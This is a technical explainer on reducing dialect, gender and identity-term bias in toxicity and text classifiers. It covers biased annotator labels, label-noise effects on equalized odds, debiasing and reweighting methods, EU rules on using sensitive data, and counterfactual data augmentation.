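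Choosing different annotators may not be enough. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the five datasets, yet the classifier trained on it still called AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators with more racist beliefs rated AAE as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. Language models are not a neutral substitute for human annotators. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them rated the same messages as more toxic when they were written in AAE.

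### Why equal error rates can preserve the bias

Suppose annotators label 1,000 tweets in AAE and 1,000 in white-aligned English. In each set, 100 are really toxic. The annotators label all the white-aligned tweets correctly but call 180 of the 900 harmless AAE tweets toxic. The table compares a classifier that copies the annotators with one that is always right:

| | Copies the annotators | Always right |
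|---|---|---|
| TPR against the labels, AAE | 100% | 36% |
| TPR against the labels, white-aligned | 100% | 100% |
| FPR against the labels, both groups | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless AAE tweets it really flags | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless white-aligned tweets it really flags | 0% | 0% |

The copy satisfies equalized odds even though it flags a fifth of the harmless AAE tweets. The perfect classifier violates equalized odds because it flags only 100 of the 280 AAE tweets that annotators called toxic. Enforcing equal error rates against biased labels therefore preserves the bias and may lead a developer to reject a better classifier. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) confirmed in simulations that when the share of wrong labels differed between groups, the best possible classifier violated equalized odds, so enforcing equalized odds could not recover it.

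Biased labels can also hide a real gap between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong and the other group's are all correct. A classifier's TPR is 50% in both groups when measured against these labels, but 67% in the mislabelled group and 50% in the other when measured against the correct ones. Wang and colleagues propose estimating how often the labels are wrong in each group and using the estimates to correct both the training objective and the fairness requirement.

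A simpler check is to recalculate the gap under different assumptions about the labels. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending, where the data record arrests rather than offences. They found that even small label biases can cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness.

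The toxicity filter from the previous section had an FPR of 20% for group A and 5% for group B, a gap of 15 points. If 40 of the 160 comments about A counted as true positives were in fact harmless, A's FPR would be 200 out of 840, and the gap would grow to 19 points. If instead 40 of the 160 comments about A counted as false positives were toxic, the gap would shrink to 11 points.

### Filtering, debiased training and relabelling

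Correcting labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic methods that leave the labels unchanged. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on the Founta dataset. They merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic label, removed spam, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT.

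For debiased training, the researchers built a simple classifier that used only the suspected shortcut, such as the number of swear words in a tweet or the probability that it was in African American English. They then trained the full model in combination with this classifier. Because the simple classifier already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, the combined predictions improve less if the full model learns it too. After training, they kept only the full model.

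Data filtering removes examples that are too easy to classify, on the assumption that a shortcut makes them easy, so the developer does not have to name the shortcut. The algorithm AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards examples that most of them label correctly. DataMaps tracks the model's confidence in the right label during training. Examples are "easy" if the confidence stays high, "hard" if it stays low and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates. Each filter kept a third of the training data, and Zhou and colleagues used a random third for comparison.

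They measured dialect bias by the FPR on AAE tweets in the Founta test set and by the difference in flagging rates between African American and white authors in a sample of 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their own race. The last column shows F1, which combines precision and TPR for the toxic label.

| Training data or method | FPR on AAE tweets | Gap in flagging by author's race | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
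| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 points | 92.3 |
| Debiased training for dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points | 92.3 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 5.0 points | 92.2 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 points | 91.9 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0% | 5.4 points | 92.5 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% | 5.3 points | 92.6 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5% | 7.8 points | 91.9 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 points | 91.6 |

Most of the automatic methods barely changed the false positive rate on tweets in African American English. Training on the hard examples lowered it by three points but barely changed the gap in flagging rates between author groups. AFLite narrowed that gap by about a point, but training on a random third of the data narrowed it by nearly half as much. If African Americans wrote about 9% of the sampled tweets, which was their share of the survey's participants, their flagging rate has a margin of error of about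 two points. The smaller differences between methods may therefore be due to chance.

The methods worked better on individual words. Debiased training reduced the FPR on tweets with swear words from 65% to about 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to about 90%. It did not help with neutral mentions of minorities. Training on the hard examples reduced the FPR on tweets with these mentions from 10.2% to 6.3% without lowering accuracy.

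Relabelling gave the best result on both measures of dialect bias. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet should keep its label when translated into white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3 four sample translations and had it translate the African American English (AAE) tweets in the training data. If a classifier classified the translation of a tweet labelled toxic as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. F1 was slightly lower, but this is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same bias and a model can score well by reproducing it.

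The researchers warned against using this procedure in practice. When they checked 50 of the changed labels by hand, they agreed with only 84%. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training and could add toxic language of its own. A translation can also remove the word that might have caused offence, as when GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy". The researchers recommended having people write the translations and using annotators who speak AAE or know it well. A developer with a limited budget could start with the AAE texts that annotators called toxic, because Zhou and colleagues found labels to correct among these.

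### Inferring the group

Inferring a protected attribute introduces errors. In the data of Sap and colleagues, the inferred probability of AAE had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether tweet authors described themselves as African American. The gap also depended on whether tweets were grouped by dialect or by race. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, 2.1 times the figure for white-aligned tweets. It gave tweets by African American users an average of 20.0%, 1.5 times the figure for tweets by white users. A developer who infers dialect should therefore report a gap between dialects, not between races.

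Random mistakes in the inferred attribute make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of harmless texts and true FPRs of 20% and 5%. If the developer mistakenly puts a random 10% of each group's texts in the other group, the measured FPRs will be 18.5% and 6.5%, so the gap will appear to be 12 points instead of 15.

Mistakes in the group information can also exaggerate a gap if they depend on the same words as the classifier's decisions. Davidson and colleagues note that some words associated with abuse in their datasets may also have helped the dialect model to identify AAE. Tweets without such words would then be less likely to count as AAE. They kept only users whose tweets averaged at least 80% AAE or at least 80% white-aligned language. This reduced the number of uncertain cases but left only 15.6 million of 59.2 million tweets, and it may have excluded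 people who switch between dialects.

### Reducing bias without group labels

Some methods, such as AFLite and DataMaps, do not use the protected attribute in training. Nor does the method in *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025), which attaches a small network, called a bias detector, to each layer of the encoder. The detector uses that layer's output to predict whether the classifier will label a text correctly, without access to the correct label. If it predicts success with high confidence, the method marks the text as biased, on the assumption that the classifier is using a shortcut. The method also marks texts that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training then teaches the encoder to produce embeddings from which other networks cannot distinguish marked texts from the rest.

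Yin and colleagues compared MABR with two other methods that need no group labels. JTT trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. BLIND gives less weight to examples on which an auxiliary model can predict the classifier's success. The comparison also included INLP and R-LACE, two forms of linear erasure that do need group labels. The tasks were sentiment in tweets, with dialect as the attribute, and occupation in BiasBios, with gender as the attribute. The gap is the root mean square of the TPR gaps, and all these results are for BERT:

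| Method | Group labels | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: gap | Occupation: accuracy | Occupation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.1% | 0.243 | 86.9% | 0.135 |
| MABR | No | 76.6% | 0.137 | 85.7% | 0.101 |
| JTT | No | 76.2% | 0.191 | 84.9% | 0.132 |
| BLIND | No | 75.9% | 0.202 | 82.6% | 0.136 |
| INLP | Yes | 75.3% | 0.198 | 85.7% | 0.131 |
| R-LACE | Yes | 73.9% | 0.140 | 86.8% | 0.133 |

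MABR had the smallest gap on both tasks and lost at most about one point of accuracy. On occupations, the other methods hardly changed the gap. These results are averages of five runs by MABR's developers, so independent tests would make the evidence stronger.

Methods of this kind cannot correct biased labels, because they count a prediction as right when it matches the label. In the sentiment task, the labels came from emojis in the tweets, so annotators' views of AAE did not affect them. Yin and colleagues also had group information for their test data. Without it, a developer can still train with MABR but cannot tell whether the gap has narrowed.

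### What EU law allows

European Union data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, but the ordinary data protection rules still apply to it. The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) use special-category data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include tools that filter job applications, but a toxicity filter would not normally count as one.

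The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened this permission. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). A new Article 4a replaces the old provision and also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use a system. These additional groups may use the permission only for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for such bias.

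The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
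- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

A developer who wants to use authors' ethnic origin to test a toxicity filter would therefore have to explain why template sentences or anonymised comments were not enough. The ban on access by other parties also appears to rule out sending the data to an outside company for annotation. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards.

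## Rebalancing and reweighting the training data

Once the labels are reliable, a developer can change how often each combination of group and label occurs in the training data. A classifier learns to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity when too few harmless texts mention it, so one remedy is to add more harmless texts that do.

### Adding harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues tried this on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted how many comments with each term were toxic:

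| Identity term | Share toxic | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 57.4% | 868 |
| homosexual | 34.4% | 202 |
| Mexican | 21.6% | 116 |
| blind | 14.8% | 257 |
| black | 13.1% | 1,123 |
| All comments | 9.6% | 159,686 |

Dixon and colleagues checked 51 identity terms. For the terms most skewed towards toxic texts, they added enough harmless texts to bring the ratio of toxic to harmless into line with the whole dataset. The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. To check this, they had 1,000 of the texts labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. In total they added 4,620 texts to a training set of 127,820, an increase of 3.6%. If the training set had the same mix as the full data, "gay" alone needed about 3,500 of the added texts.

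When adding the new texts, the team also balanced each term separately among short, medium and long comments. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the classifier, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length. If the added texts had all been long, the classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts but kept treating it as toxic in short ones.

To separate the effect of balance from the effect of extra data, the researchers trained a control version with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times and tested it on their 77,000 template sentences and on 31,866 real comments.

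| | Original data | Random texts added | Balancing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED, templates | 7.41 | 7.77 | 5.29 |
| FNED, templates | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC, real comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The figures in the first two rows are per classifier. Dixon and colleagues printed figures ten times as large, apparently because they summed the ten runs. Balancing reduced the FPED by 29%, so a term's false positive rate (FPR) differed from the overall rate by about 11 points on average instead of 15. Adding random texts did not help, so the improvement came from the balancing. AUC on real comments hardly changed.

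The bias measurements come only from templates, however, and similar retraining of Perspective helped much less on real comments.

### Resampling and weighting

A developer with no source of new texts can rebalance the existing ones. Oversampling repeats examples of combinations of group and label that are too rare, and undersampling deletes examples of those that are too common. Weighting keeps one copy of each example and multiplies its contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by a weight. An example with a weight of 2 counts as much as two copies.

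The standard weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. For group *g* and label *y*, the weight is

*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments about group A, of which 200 are toxic, and 1,000 about group B, of which 100 are toxic:

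| | Comments | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, toxic | 200 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 150 |
| A, not toxic | 800 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 850 |
| B, toxic | 100 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 150 |
| B, not toxic | 900 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 850 |

After weighting, 15% of the comments about each group are toxic, the same as the overall share in the unweighted data. Knowing which group a comment mentions no longer helps predict the label.

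Some training programs do not accept weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the data to match the weighted counts, for example by dropping 50 of the 200 toxic comments about A. They can choose the examples at random or take those closest to the classifier's decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. They tested the second option on US census data, using a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000. Without resampling, the tree gave men the high-income label 16.5 percentage points more often than women. Resampling cut this gap to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%. The method aims to close this gap, and so achieve demographic parity, by making the label independent of the group.

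Another scheme gives all four combinations the same total weight. In the example, each would count as 500 comments, with weights of 2.50, 0.63, 5.00 and 0.56. Group and label are again independent, but toxic comments now carry half of the total weight instead of 15%. This multiplies the odds of toxicity by 5.7, so a comment with a 15% chance of being toxic would score about 0.5. Unless the developer raises the threshold, the filter will flag many more harmless comments about both groups. Equal totals are also harder to reach by resampling. Undersampling would leave 100 comments per combination and discard 1,600 of the 2,000, while oversampling would include each toxic comment about B nine times.

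### What the weights do to error rates

Zhang and colleagues tested Kamiran and Calders' weights on the Wikipedia comments. They argue that a dataset may be a distorted sample of a world in which toxicity does not depend on the group a comment mentions. If the distortion depends only on group and label, the weights undo it. They estimated the weights from each comment's identity terms and length. With the weights, the FPED on the templates was 4.80 and the FNED 2.49, both lower than with Dixon's added texts, and AUC on real comments was 0.956. On Civil Comments, the weights reduced the FPED from 3.09 to 0.09, while AUC on real comments fell from 0.928 to 0.922.

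These tests favour the method, because every term in the templates has the same share of toxic sentences. Real groups can differ in how much abuse they attract, and then the weights have a cost. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that for a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, the weights shift the log-odds of every prediction for group *g* by

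logit P(*Y* = 1) − logit P(*Y* = 1 | *G* = *g*)

where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example, this multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.71 for comments about A and by 1.59 for comments about B. Two comments that would both have scored 0.50 now score 0.41 if they are about A and 0.61 if they are about B. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags fewer harmless comments about A but also misses more of the abuse.

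Ionescu and colleagues measured this drawback in 3,000 simulated datasets with correct labels. In one set-up, a fifth of the people belonged to a group in which 13.5% had the condition the classifier was meant to detect, compared with 10% of everyone else. The weights narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. But about three quarters of that change came from more missed cases in the smaller group, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it would not have revealed the problem.

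When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2.0 points. The weights pull both groups towards the overall rate, which is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group moves further. For a toxicity filter, the group most at risk is therefore a small one that attracts a lot of abuse. The simulations used numerical data with an explicit group variable, and the effect may be less regular in text, where only the wording reveals the group. The effect may even be beneficial if the labels are wrong. For example, if annotators have labelled harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, lower scores for those tweets correct an error.

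Surana found a similar trade-off on Civil Comments when training DistilBERT with equal total weight for each combination of group and label. BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups tested, for example from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay and lesbian people, so harmless comments about these groups less often scored higher than toxic comments that did not mention them. But BNSP AUC fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it, for example from 0.96 to 0.86 for men. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap in error rates fell from 16.5 to 12.6 points for gay and lesbian people but rose from 16.7 to 22.8 for black people, though both groups had few test comments. The weights also made calibration less equal across groups.

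### Which form of balance narrows the TPR gap

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared three ways to balance data with many classes, using BiasBios. The first equalises the total numbers of women and men. The second equalises women and men within each occupation but leaves some occupations larger than others. The third gives all 56 combinations of gender and occupation the same size. They tested each with weights and with undersampling, using a small neural network on fixed BERT embeddings. The gap in true positive rate (TPR) is again the root mean square over occupations, here in percentage points and averaged over five runs.

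| Balance | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Women and men overall | Weights | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Women and men overall | Undersampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Within each occupation | Weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Within each occupation | Undersampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All combinations equal | Weights | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
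| All combinations equal | Undersampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Equalising the overall numbers of women and men had almost no effect, because they were already similar and the skew lies within occupations. Weighting every combination of gender and occupation equally gave the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Undersampling within occupations was the best compromise, reducing the gap by 6.3 points and accuracy by 2.9 points. Part of the accuracy loss arose because the researchers chose the training settings with the smallest gap among those that stayed above a minimum accuracy.

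They also used tweets labeled happy or sad, in a training set where 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in standard English were sad. Weighting the tweets to balance the data perfectly reduced the TPR gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%, but most of the gap remained. Reversing the skew slightly, so that only 40% of tweets matched the original pattern, reduced the gap to 11.3 points. They chose 40% because it gave the best results on the test data, so the gain may be smaller on new tweets.

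The gap may remain partly because the two groups express the same sentiment differently. Han and colleagues therefore gave the model an additional encoder for each group. With balanced weights, this version had a gap of 13.8 points and an accuracy of 74.9%. Without balanced weights, the gap was 65.2 points because the model used the group to predict the sentiment. This version needs the author's group for every new tweet, and few websites have that information.

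### Where rebalancing fails

Repeating a few examples or weighting them heavily can lead a model to memorise them. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments, where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. They balanced the two labels and tracked accuracy on whichever combination of label and group mention the model classified worst. When they balanced by oversampling or weighting, this accuracy collapsed during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the rarest toxic comments.

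Stopping the training early appears to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires validation data with group labels. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, likewise found that group information matters more for choosing between models than for training them. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation data. The same study found that simple data balancing did as well on the worst-scoring group as more complicated methods.

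Undersampling doesn't repeat any examples, and it avoided the collapse on Civil Comments. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a 2020 study also found that undersampling the majority worked in models with more parameters than training examples, while giving the minority more weight failed. Such a model can fit every training example almost perfectly, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying that loss by a weight makes little difference.

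But undersampling discards data, which can include the most important examples. LaBonte and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy for the worst-scoring group in a set of bird photographs, because the larger class contained a small group, which undersampling made even smaller. The same could happen to a toxicity filter if a developer deleted harmless comments at random and lost some of the few that mention a particular group. On Civil Comments, the researchers got the best results by deleting only part of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller one.

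Very small combinations are a problem for any scheme that gives all combinations equal total weight. With 160,000 comments in 20 combinations, each comment in a combination of 50 would have a weight of 160, so a single wrong label would count 160 times. Surana capped the weights at 50 for this reason.

Balancing several attributes at once leaves even fewer examples in each combination. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that two labels and *k* two-valued attributes require 2^(*k*+1) weights, so five attributes would require 64. BiasBios has 56 combinations of gender and occupation, the smallest with only about 90 training biographies. Adding two more two-valued attributes would raise the number of combinations to 224.

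Balancing each attribute separately needs fewer weights but can miss bias against particular combinations. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comments about black women, black men, white women and white men, and that 30% of the comments about black women and about white men are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. The toxic share is then 20% for each gender and each race, so weights for gender alone or race alone would all be 1. The classifier could still learn to treat mentions of black women as a sign of toxicity. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that a 2021 study by Subramanian and others found this weakness in debiasing methods that handle each attribute independently.

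## Writing counterfactual copies of the training texts

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) creates new training examples by rewriting existing texts, whereas rebalancing can only reuse the texts a developer already has. For example, CDA turns a male surgeon's biography into a female surgeon's and keeps the label "surgeon". If a training set has 85 biographies of male surgeons and 15 of female surgeons, adding a copy of each biography with the gender swapped gives 100 for each gender. Once the developer has done this for every occupation, "he" and "she" no longer help to predict the label.

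### The basic procedure

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced CDA under this name. For a training set *D* of texts *x* with labels *y*, and a rewriting rule *c*, the enlarged training set is

*D′* = *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of words that differ only in the group they name, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
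2. Find every word in the text that is on the list.
3. Replace each with its partner, in both directions at once.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Add the copy to the training set, or put it in place of the original.

In the sentence "Her patients trust her", from a surgeon's biography, the first "her" is a possessive and the second is an object, so a program that always changed "her" to "him" would write "Him patients trust him". Lu and colleagues therefore use part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role, to produce "His patients trust him". In the other direction, "his" and "him" both become "her".

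In a toxicity dataset, the harmless comment "Some people are gay" gives the copy "Some people are straight", also labelled harmless.

Swapping words from a list can also produce nonsense. In an example from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), a biography says that Amy received her Bachelor of Science. The list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", so the copy says that Frank received his "Spinster of Science".

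### Choosing the words

Many gendered words have no exact equivalent for the other gender. The swap list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress", which would turn "She is a manager" into "He is a manageress". Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, rejected "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic. A language model can save some of the work of compiling a list, but someone still has to check it. The team had GPT-4.1 propose more than 1,100 words for each gender and kept 324 of the most frequent pairs. One member then checked these by hand, which left 142.

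Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, used word embeddings to extend a list of ten word pairs. For a pair such as "man" and "woman", they took the ten words closest to each and formed all 100 combinations. They kept a combination if the 500 nearest neighbours of its two words overlapped enough. Their examples of possible pairs include "father" and "mother", and also "guy" and "wife", though swapping the latter two would change more than gender.

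Lists of group terms also have to fit the country. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 Dutch terms for social groups. They included Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out Sikhs, who rarely feature in Dutch hate speech.

When an attribute has more than two groups, each term has several possible replacements. With 50 identity terms, a comment that contains one of them has 49 possible copies. A developer can write them all, draw one at random or allow swaps only within a category, for example one religion for another. Bauer and colleagues' dictionary method swapped terms only within a category, and matched nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives. It produced 20,393 copies from 2,649 posts.

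### Names

If a program changes the pronouns in a text about Queen Elizabeth but not her name, the copy contradicts itself. Lu and colleagues avoided this by not changing a gendered word if it referred to someone the text named. But biographies are about named people, so this rule would leave many of the pronouns in them unchanged.

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019) points out that the rule can even strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy does the same, so the training set contains the association between men and power twice.

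Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, replaced names with placeholders before swapping gendered words, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". This avoids a mismatch between name and pronoun, but a classifier trained on placeholders should also be given new texts with the names replaced.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the names instead. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US birth records and paired them by how common they were and how strongly they indicated gender. Without the gender criterion, "John" might become "Taylor", which both men and women use, and the copy would often fail to change the gender. Frequency matters because if the common name "James" became the rare "Sybil", then "Sybil" would appear almost only in contexts typical of men and would become a sign of those contexts. The team used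 an algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total difference on the two criteria. A separate program identified which words were names, since "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words.

### Adding copies or replacing the originals

Adding a copy of every text doubles the training data and gives it unusual word statistics, because almost every word then occurs an even number of times. Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed counterfactual data substitution, which replaces each document by its rewritten copy with a probability of one half. The method makes this choice once per document so that a person's gender does not change partway through.

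Substitution balances the groups only on average. In the example of 100 surgeons, the expected number of female biographies afterwards would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5. For an occupation with ten biographies, the expected number would be 5, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a developer whose data includes rare classes has a reason to add copies instead.

Görge and colleagues calculate how many sentences they must change to make the groups equally frequent, and rewrite only those. Among the surgeons, that would mean rewriting 35 of the 85 male biographies. Görge and colleagues balance the dataset as a whole because they prepare unlabelled text for language models. A classifier developer would have to balance the groups within each label, since Han and colleagues found that equalising only the total numbers of women and men hardly narrowed the gap.

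### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing the gender of one noun affects the words around it. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", so four of the six words change. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes these changes automatically. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of the chosen noun, infers which other words must change and writes the new forms.

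For the inference, the program chooses the most probable sequence of grammatical tags **m**, such as "feminine singular", given the grammatical links *T* between words and their parts of speech **p**:

P(**m** | *T*, **p**) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(*m*ᵢ) · ψ(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ | *p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ, ℓ)

The product runs over all linked pairs of words *i* and *j*, and ℓ is the type of link. The factor ψ is large when the tags of two linked words agree as the language requires. The factor φ is larger when a word keeps its original tag, so the program avoids unnecessary changes.

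Zmigrod and colleagues tested the program on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had rewritten. Excluding the chosen nouns, it found 74% of the words that needed a new gender in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, compared with 51% and 40% for simple hand-written rules. The program had particular trouble with words joined by "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it could change "ingeniero" and leave "escritor" masculine, because it did not identify both words as describing the same person.

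### Changing several words together

Swapping one word at a time can separate words that belong together, such as "Christians" and "church". Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, therefore replaces sensitive words both individually and in combination.

A text with *n* sensitive words, each with one possible replacement, has 2ⁿ − 1 possible counterfactual copies. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four sensitive words ("she", "church", "white" and "guy") and therefore 15 copies. Lohia treats changes in separate clauses as independent and combines words only within a clause, which leaves six copies. A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic ones.

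A riskier extension of the method finds other words that influenced the classifier's decision and replaces them with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman" with the same label. In a sentiment or toxicity dataset, replacing "polite" with "rude" could make that label wrong.

### Training a model to rewrite texts

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced the rules with a trained model. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers helped produce 98,583 pairs of texts, each pairing an original with a version that changed a person's gender, race or age. The team used these pairs to fine-tune BART, a language model with 406 million parameters. The fine-tuned model takes a text, a word in it and the new attribute, and rewrites everything that depends on that word.

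For a sentence that began "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", the rewriter correctly wrote "his friends cheek". One rule-based program wrote "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing. On a test set, the rewriter's texts differed from the human versions by 5.2 words on average, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two programs. The rewriter can also adjust words that no list of pairs would cover. When asked to make an eleven-year-old narrator a young adult, it changed the age to twenty and "boys my age" to "men my age".

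A trained rewriter can still introduce falsehoods. Qian and colleagues' model changed Queen Victoria into a nonexistent King Victor, and they warn against using it on datasets for detecting misinformation. The generator in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* avoided "Spinster of Science", but in the same biography it changed a Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing. This error matters little if the label is "nurse" but would matter if the label depended on qualifications.

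### Editing the embedding and turning it back into text

All these methods start from a word that names a group, and they leave most proxies unchanged. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) tried to change the proxies too, by editing the embedding of the whole text. They used an encoder to turn each biography into an embedding, then transformed the embeddings of men's biographies so that their mean and covariance matched those of women's, or the reverse. Another model turns the new embedding back into text. It generates a first guess, compares the guess's embedding with the new one and revises the text to bring the two closer.

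Human readers judged 86% of the rewritten men's biographies to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals. They judged 82% of the rewritten women's biographies to be about men, compared with 3% of the originals, but found these rewritten copies significantly less readable.

The method also changes content other than gender. One original biography described Barry Wax, a lawyer who handled "a variety of different issues" and whom a directory had selected for 2017–2018. In the copy, the lawyer became Ms. Wax, the selection moved to 2016, and the listed specialities included bankruptcy and family law. In a stronger version of the edit, she worked in "all areas of family law", including child custody. These changes may introduce a stereotype about which kind of law women practise. The label "lawyer" is still correct, but a developer who wanted to change only the gender would not get that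 result.

### Copies written by large language models

Large language models can rewrite texts without special training. Bauer and colleagues tested two prompts on Dutch posts. One asked the model to replace the social group in a post with another of its choice, and the other gave it their list of 85 terms. The model's copies were generally closer to correct Dutch than the dictionary method's, which could produce the equivalent of "a black" where the language model wrote "a black person".

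The list of terms made the model too literal. The Dutch expression "iemand zwart maken" literally means "to make someone black" and figuratively means to discredit them. The model changed "zwart" to "wit" (white), which makes no sense. It also changed a phrase about coming out as a woman into one about coming out as old. When the model could choose its own terms, it kept to gender in that phrase and could change typically Dutch names to Arabic-sounding ones. But it also replaced the colours of a football club with levels of education. More fluent copies did not guarantee a fairer classifier, since another method with less realistic copies produced smaller gaps on templates.

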